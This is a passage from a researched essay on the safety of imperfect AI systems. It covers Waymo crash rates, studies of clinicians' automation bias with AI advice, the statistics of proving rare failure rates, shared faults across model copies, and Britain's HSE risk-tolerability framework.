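The best comparison suggests that Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, through January 2025. The researchers calculated Waymo's crash rates from its mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, then compared them with rates for human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar types of vehicle.

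Waymo had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an inflated airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also less frequent. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash.

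Waymo's own researchers did this work, which is a reason for caution but not for dismissing it. Outsiders can examine the crash reports, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the method is biased against Waymo unless researchers correct for this.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, because those people are on its roads. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would need to compare it with other careful, sober drivers, and its advantage would be smaller.

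Waymo's more recent figures are similar, but the news reports that carry them don't explain how they were calculated. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* quoted the company as saying it had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a rate about 92% lower. In September 2026, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

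These crash rates are compatible with the recalls because almost none of the incidents behind the recalls was a crash. When a car drives past a school bus or through roadworks without hitting anyone, it adds miles but no crash to the statistics, which very slightly lowers the crash rate. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that such behaviour is safe. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, 19 passes would still have about a 98% chance of producing no collision.

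Conversely, a crash can happen without any contradiction of what people know. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. A good human driver might have hit the child too. People know that children may run out near a school at drop-off time, so the question is whether the car was going slowly enough before it could see the child.

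The 2025 comparison also describes older software, because its data end before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault. It provides little evidence about freeway driving, because Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Its 56.7 million miles are also too few to compare deaths, which are rare per mile even among human drivers.

Waymo's errors also cluster in a way that human drivers' errors usually don't. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a new fault can appear throughout the fleet within weeks, and several cars can make the same mistake on one day, as seven did in the Bay Area. No single change would have led thousands of human drivers to start driving past school buses. Shared software also let Waymo update all 3,067 cars in under two weeks in November 2025, faster than anyone could correct that many human drivers.

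## Why people who check the outputs miss errors

One reason for not worrying much about absurd outputs is that somebody will notice them. An app that rates the air "good" does little harm to someone who can see ash falling outside. But to stop an error, a person has to see the output, know the fact it contradicts, have time to react and be able to overrule the machine. Few of the errors described so far meet all these conditions:

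| Error | Can a person see it? | Would they know it is wrong? | Is there time? | Can they overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" air during heavy smoke | yes | yes, by looking outside | yes | yes |
| Traffic light labelled both red and green | rarely, because the labels stay inside the car's software | yes | seldom | only with someone at the controls |
| Diabetes risk that falls over time | only if the screen shows several periods | yes | yes | yes |
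| Pneumonia risk lowered by asthma | yes, as an ordinary number | not from the number | yes | yes |
| False statement in a summary of records | yes | only by knowing the patient or opening the notes | often not | yes |
| Referral missing from a treatment plan | no | only with specialist knowledge | yes | yes |

The most absurd errors are not always the easiest to catch. Anyone would reject a label that marks a traffic light as both red and green, but a robotaxi's passengers never see the label. A doctor sees a patient's pneumonia risk score, but a misleadingly low score looks like any other. People can also miss errors they are in a position to catch. The Uber operator in Tempe could have taken control but was looking down, and Waymo's remote worker looked at the school bus and still gave the wrong answer.

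A faulty risk score can go unnoticed in many hospitals at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a commercial risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily judge how often the alerts are wrong overall.

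Doctors are also poorly equipped to reject claims about research they have never read. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written summaries of fabricated studies persuaded acute care physicians, who had no real results to compare them with.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. BI-RADS is a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

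The results below include group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America:

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

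Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases that the AI labelled wrongly. The gaps are larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, rather than with accuracy after no suggestion. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been right 60% of the time, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

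*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). For scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience apparently kept them from being misled by the false marks, although each group had only three readers.

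An AI tool's failure to mark a cancer may be more dangerous than a false mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median share they detected fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. But they did better with the tool on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

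Readers can inspect the spot where a false mark appears, but when a mark is missing they have no reason to look again. The study was small, and the researchers chose a test set with an unusually high number of AI errors, so 39% is not an estimate for ordinary screening.

AI support can bring a large net benefit even when it causes automation bias. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two human readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Readers may overlook some cancers because the AI missed them, but still find more in total with its help.

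### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

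*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that physicians in the group with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

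These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice reached the correct diagnosis about 62% of the time in the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The faulty advice would then have lowered their accuracy in those cases by nearly 29 percentage points.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have such a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

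People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital would therefore gain little by replacing a model with a human adviser who was wrong just as often.

### Errors that survived in discharge summaries

The trials above planted errors or chose cases because they contained errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with real patients, where the errors were ones a model happened to make. A paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that were either put together by staff from templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

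Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the records didn't support but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly, so 20 of these 44 errors reached the final documents. With only 22 errors of each type, the exact rates are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just seen the child may question an unsupported statement added to what they wrote. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to notice because it replaces something the doctor wrote. For example, "BS normal" can mean normal breath sounds or normal bowel sounds. Both are plausible findings in a healthy child, so a tired doctor may read the wrong expansion as the one they meant.

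None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the evaluators rated as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. This is reassuring about the errors that remained, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out rare serious ones. If 5% of such records had a serious error, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in 58.

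A second reviewer can catch some of the errors the first one misses. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports on Small and colleagues' study of hospital summaries at NYU Langone. Residents (doctors still in training) edited the AI drafts more lightly than the other drafts, and the senior physicians who read the results flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the AI drafts may also have had more errors to begin with.

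### Why a better model may get weaker checks

Suppose a doctor reviews 50 outputs a day. If one in 20 is wrong, the doctor has two or three errors to find every day. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the doctor has one to find every 20 working days on average, and the chance of no errors in 20 days is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Missed errors make the model look even more accurate, because the doctor takes them for correct outputs. A doctor who catches half of the errors will find one roughly every 40 days. At a minute per check, that is 33 hours of work for each error found, so the doctor may start to skim.

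The number of errors that get through depends on both the model and the reviewer. With invented catch rates:

| Errors per 10,000 outputs | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |

Halving the model's errors from 100 to 50 makes the outcome worse here because the reviewer has become less careful. But only 20 errors got through originally, so any model that makes fewer than 20 is an improvement even if nobody checks its work.

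The evidence that catch rates fall in this way is indirect. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after. The doctors may have lost some of the habit of looking, though a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

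*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality if AI sorts mammograms into lists with more cancers than usual. Reviewers could likewise become less ready to suspect an error when errors are rare. The trials of faulty advice can't show whether this happens, because they gave wrong advice on 12 of 40 mammograms or three of six cases, often enough that participants could have become suspicious.

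### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants often chose the human even after seeing the algorithm perform better. A single absurd output can therefore lead someone to ignore a model whose other answers would have helped, a harm that test scores don't measure.

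Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to the widespread use of automated recommendations for choices ranging from films to romantic partners. This preference is compatible with aversion to algorithms if people start out trusting an algorithm and turn against it when they see it fail. A doctor could then accept a model's errors for months, notice one, and start rejecting its good advice.

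Physicians sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Physicians in the NOHARM study also often left out appropriate suggestions.

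Editing can remove useful material as well as errors. The *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine* summarizes a South Korean study in which independent physicians rated emergency discharge notes on a scale from 1 to 5. For completeness, unedited AI drafts scored 4.34, AI drafts edited by doctors scored 4.23, and notes written without AI scored 4.03.

To be useful, a measure has to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may only make them reject more of both. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and accept 99% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points, the reviewer stops five more errors but rejects 95 more correct outputs.

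### What helps reviewers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of one way to help physicians catch errors in AI advice. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

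The trial doesn't show how much each part contributed. The colour probably matters more, since a physician can't use a single accuracy figure to work out which of six answers to doubt. But the errors were planted, and other models may be worse at spotting the errors a model makes naturally. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that different models often fail on the same question, so an error they share could get a green light.

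Explanations can help if they give the reader something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared different forms of explanation, and *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarizes the results from 101 US radiologists, who each assessed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning, which a radiologist can compare with the scan at each step, improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses, which mainly offers more plausible answers, made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

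Some explanations, such as coloured maps of the parts of an image that mattered, are computed after the prediction. Sánchez warns that these don't reproduce the model's calculation and can raise trust without helping doctors recognise errors.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some control may therefore lead reviewers who distrust a model to use it more, but it doesn't address automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much. Adjustments can also make a good forecast worse.

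Hospitals can also make checks quicker. After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the fact's source, so doctors could verify it without searching the whole record. Becker's reports no measured effect yet. Hospitals can test whether such changes work by comparing the model's original drafts with the signed versions and the patients' records, as Yesil recommends.

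## Why a low average error rate can still be unacceptable

People miss some of a model's errors, so part of the case for using it has to be that it makes few. A low average error rate is usually enough when a wrong answer does little harm. When a wrong answer can kill, a low average may not be enough, for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Errors that cost different amounts

An error rate counts all errors equally. Suppose two models each examine 10,000 scans for signs of cancer, and a missed cancer does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm:

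| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 150 | 490 |
| Missed cancers | 50 | 10 |
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Total harm (one false alarm = 1) | 5,150 | 1,490 |

The expected harm per scan is the probability of each kind of error times the harm it does:

model A: 0.015 × 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.515

model B: 0.049 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.149

Model A is right more often but does more than three times as much harm. Model B is better whenever a missed cancer is more than 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so any weight above 8.5 gives the same ranking. For comparison, NOHARM weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one.

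Safety regulators also consider both probability and harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a risk as the likelihood of harm together with a measure of its effect. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees would be absurd, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Harms are often harder to compare than in that example. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) notes that there are no generally agreed values for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for deaths from causes that people especially dread.

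This is a good reason not to choose models by accuracy alone, but it isn't a reason to reject a model whose expected harm is low. It also isn't specific to contradictory outputs, since labeling a red light only "green" is more dangerous than labeling it both red and green.

### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

A model may seem safe only because nobody has tested it for long enough. Suppose it fails dangerously with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can work out how large *p* would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

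(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. A hospital that checks 300 outputs and finds no dangerous error can therefore claim a rate below about 1 in 100, but not a rate of zero.

By the rule of three, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in 10,000, which is often practical. Aviation's target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is much stricter, at about one in a billion flight hours, so the same rule requires three billion hours without such a failure. Even 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would take about 340 years to log that many hours.

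In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

Developers fix faults as they test, so a program's failure rate can fall from one version to the next. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement for an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

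Testing takes less time for a program that receives few inputs. If it handles one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. A hospital risk score is more like such a program than like flight software. But the tester also needs to know the right answer for each test, and for a risk score that means following up real patients.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

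Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to automated cars in 2016. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive this far without a single death:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This is the minimum, since real cars will sometimes be involved in deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more miles. A count of *x* deaths has a standard deviation of about √*x*, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. That share falls to 0.2 at about 96 deaths, which correspond to 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

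The distances are much shorter for injuries and crashes, which happen more often:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

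The last row gives the cars an 80% chance of passing the test if they are 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test driving alone.

Fleets have since grown. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes under three years, the 161 million needed for injuries takes about a year and a half, and 11 billion takes more than a century. The mileage argument is therefore much weaker for injuries than it used to be, but it still holds for deaths unless the cars are far safer than people.

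The calculation also assumes that mileage is the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on that condition. Strigini adds that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. But developers keep changing the software, and a new release can bring a new fault, as Waymo's school-bus problem showed.

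Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose combining a clean record with evidence from how developers built and checked the network. A simplified example shows how much this can help. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a network has no dangerous fault, and expect a faulty one to fail once in 1,000 cases. A faulty network would get through 3,000 cases without failing only 5% of the time. After such a run, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to:

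(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

This result depends heavily on the 90%, which is hard to justify for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a more cautious method that needs only partial prior knowledge and assumes the worst case consistent with it. Their method still requires the network and the conditions to stay the same.

A developer who claims a one-in-a-billion failure rate needs much better evidence than a clean test record, because such a low rate is difficult to confirm by testing. This difficulty does not show that the system is dangerous.

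### When every copy has the same fault

If two doctors each miss a disease in 1% of patients, and their errors are independent, both will miss it in only one patient in 10,000. A patient who gets a second opinion from another copy of the same model may gain nothing, because both copies tend to make the same error.

Shared faults also concentrate harm in fewer years. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use their own risk score, and each score has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that kills five patients there. On average, ten hospitals a year have a fault and 50 patients die. If all the hospitals share one score with the same 1% chance of a fault, the average is still 50 deaths a year, but 99 years in 100 have no deaths and the remaining year has 5,000.

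These situations have the same average, but regulators usually do not consider them equally bad. To assess accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE uses graphs that plot the frequency of events killing *N* or more people against *N*. It based its limits on these frequencies partly on a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that they apply directly only to major industrial installations. There is no obvious way to convert them into a limit for a medical model that thousands of hospitals share.

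A backup system helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If two systems each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, both fail together once in 100 million. But if just 1% of the cases that defeat one also defeat the other, the joint rate is about one in a million. Butler and Finelli note that even when separate teams write two programs, nobody can verify by experiment that they fail independently at the low rates that matter. Zhao and colleagues add that a hard case is likely to defeat both systems. The easy question that 15 of 18 language models failed is an example.

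A repeated fault can also affect the same people every time. A model with a 1% error rate may be wrong about random patients, or it may always be wrong about the same 1% of patients, such as those with a particular combination of illnesses. HSE gives a comparable example from gas safety. In the late 1990s, the average risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning in Great Britain was one in 1.51 million a year, low enough that HSE would normally require little further action. But some landlords avoided the cost of simple safety checks, which put their tenants at higher risk, so HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity.

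There are two good replies to this argument. Human errors are not fully independent either, since many doctors learn the same mistaken rule and many drivers are tired at the same hour. Shared software is also easier to repair, as Waymo showed when it updated its whole fleet in under two weeks. Shared faults are therefore a good reason to introduce a model gradually and avoid relying on it everywhere, but not to reject one that is much more accurate than the alternative.

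### What one contradiction suggests about other faults

Caruana's team rejected its pneumonia network more because of what else the network might have learned than because of the asthma problem itself. The team took a known contradiction as a sign of unknown faults. That inference is weaker if models without serious hidden faults also often contradict what people know.

Suppose 20% of models have serious hidden faults, and testers find an absurd output in 90% of those models but in only 30% of the others. One absurd output then raises the chance of serious hidden faults to:

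(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If testers find absurd outputs in 80% of the sound models too, finding one raises the chance that a model is unsound only from 20% to 22%. This case may be closer to reality for some kinds of model. All six driving networks in the 2022 study labelled a light both red and green, so a developer could not use that error to choose between them.

Other results are also mixed on whether one error signals further problems. The pneumonia data contained more suspicious patterns, and the physical mismatch in FourCastNet 3 came before a collapse. But in *Humanity's First Exam*, failing one easy question only weakly predicted failure on similar ones.

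A contradiction is much stronger evidence of other errors when its cause is known. If asthma looks protective because the data leave out treatment, other conditions that doctors treat urgently may look protective too, and an expert knows where to search for them. An isolated mistake about one picture doesn't help an expert find others. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but usually a weak reason to reject it outright.

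### Reasons and basic competence

The arguments so far concern the total harm and its distribution, but another concerns what an institution owes each person. Suppose a hospital sends a patient with asthma home because its model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk, and the patient dies. The hospital could say that the model is right about most patients, but that does not justify this decision, which a doctor who looked at the reasoning would have rejected.

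On this view, people should be able to get a reason for a serious decision about them and challenge the decision if the reason is bad. But patients also want to survive, and many would sensibly choose a system that had a 1% death rate and gave no reasons over one that had a 2% death rate and gave clear ones. Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements accurately either. Reasons matter most when someone has time to contest a decision, such as a refusal of treatment, and much less when a car has half a second to brake.

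People may also expect protection from errors that any competent person would avoid. A surgeon whose patients survive unusually often is still at fault for operating on the wrong knee. But a hospital would be foolish to replace that surgeon with one whose patients die twice as often, when it could have someone mark the correct knee before each operation. The expectation of basic competence is therefore a better reason for accountability and simple safeguards than for giving up a system that does better overall.

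### How Britain's safety regulator defines intolerable risk

HSE combines a limit on the risk to each person with a duty to keep reducing risks below that limit. Its framework, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risks into three regions. For risks of death, the guideline boundaries are:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | change or stop the activity, barring exceptional reasons |
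| Tolerable | between these limits and 1 in a million | reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | usually no further action, unless a practicable improvement is available |

A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, expecting that someone is controlling it properly.

The framework combines different principles because HSE considers each inadequate alone. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to one person. An absolute right to protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Always requiring the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

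The meaning of "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. According to HSE, an organisation must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. A measure that cost £3 million and prevented two deaths would fail an ordinary comparison, because it would cost 1.5 times its benefit. HSE could still require it, since 1.5 times is hardly a gross disproportion. If the measure cost £200 million, the organisation could probably refuse. HSE has no formula for what counts as gross, but the greater the initial risk, the greater the disproportion must be before an organisation can refuse.

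The duty does not require zero risk. HSE says that some people will still be harmed when an organisation has done everything reasonably practicable. The upper limits rarely decide a case, because the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was one in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and one in 21,438 in construction.

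About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, out of a population of roughly 340 million. That is one in 8,600, so ordinary human driving would exceed HSE's limit for members of the public. HSE did not write the limit for this purpose, and it says in its document on nuclear power that precisely the same limits do not apply to every industry. But the comparison shows why a city cannot use a fixed limit to decide whether to allow automated cars, because if it rejected a car for exceeding the limit, it would be left with human drivers who exceed it too.

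The duty to reduce risk is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the average. If a check for lights labelled both red and green costs little, and the car can respond safely, such as by slowing down, the developer would struggle to justify leaving out the check, however good the car's record. This argument is better than claiming that any system capable of a contradiction is intolerable. The duty is less decisive for the asthma problem, because experts need time to find that kind of error, and correcting it takes evidence about untreated patients.

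The framework is old but still in use. In June 2025, HSE said that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on what is reasonably practicable, but that it did not intend to change the wider framework's principles.

### The cost of waiting for a better system

Refusing an imperfect system can leave people with a worse one. If automated cars caused 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, counting deaths from absurd errors, a city that kept them off the road would have more deaths. A family that loses someone to a drunk driver is no better off than one that loses someone to an automated car's absurd error.

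Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate the number of deaths in a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
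| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The difference of 520,000 lives amounts to 26,000 for each year of delay, or about 2,200 a month. This average is crude because most of the lives are saved in later decades. But it means that even a requirement that looks sensible could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the whole industry.

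The result did not depend on these two scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report, which compared introducing the cars when they were 10% better with waiting until they were 75% or 90% better. Introducing them at 10% saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions, and more in the long term in every combination Kalra and Groves explored.

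The weakest point in the case for the 10% policy is the assumption that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to demonstrate a 10% reduction in deaths, which is impossible before they go on sale. Kalra, who worked on both reports, acknowledges in RAND's article that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator following the policy might therefore approve a car that was 10% worse. This objection is weaker when the safety advantage is large, as in Waymo's comparison of its injury crashes with those of human drivers.

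Another assumption in the model is that cars improve faster as they drive more miles. This is plausible, but the gain from more driving depends on developers learning from failures and correcting them. It would be smaller if a few test fleets could supply most of the useful experience. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said the relationship did not influence the work.

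A lower total can also come with a greater risk to some people. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians in a city each year, and automated cars would kill 40 of each. The total would fall from 100 to 80, but the danger to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, would double. A regulator could reasonably refuse to allow the cars for that reason. In Waymo's results, by contrast, injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also less frequent than with human drivers.

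Public reaction matters too. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe self-driving car, could stop the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life. Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

Regulators usually have options between approving a system unchanged and banning it. They can allow it only on some roads, require a repair, or let a hospital use a model only where a doctor reviews the result. Kalra and Groves make a strong case against waiting for perfection, but they give no reason to leave out an inexpensive check that developers could add to cars already on the road.

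In medicine, the objection is strongest where a patient would otherwise get no care, because even the least safe system in NOHARM did better than doing nothing.

### How much safer people want machines to be

RAND's article says that studies have found little public tolerance for machines' mistakes, but it gives no figure for how much safer people want machines to be. British safety policy offers indirect evidence, because HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. If people apply a similar standard to automated cars, which endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, a car that is only 10% safer than a human driver may not satisfy them. Some researchers have considered much higher standards, and Zhao and colleagues mention a target of 100 times safer than the average driver.

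People may also demand strict controls when the average risk is low. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in southern England. According to HSE, few people had died in adventure activities before, but public consultation after the accident supported licensing them, a control that Britain normally reserved for dangerous work such as running nuclear installations. The public apparently expected an especially high standard of care from organisations that took charge of children.

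These examples show that people judge a risk by who imposes it and who bears it, as well as by its size. They do not show that people would keep the same standard if they knew it would lead to more deaths. A regulator has to take public distrust into account because people will not use a system they distrust. But that distrust is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

### What the rules require

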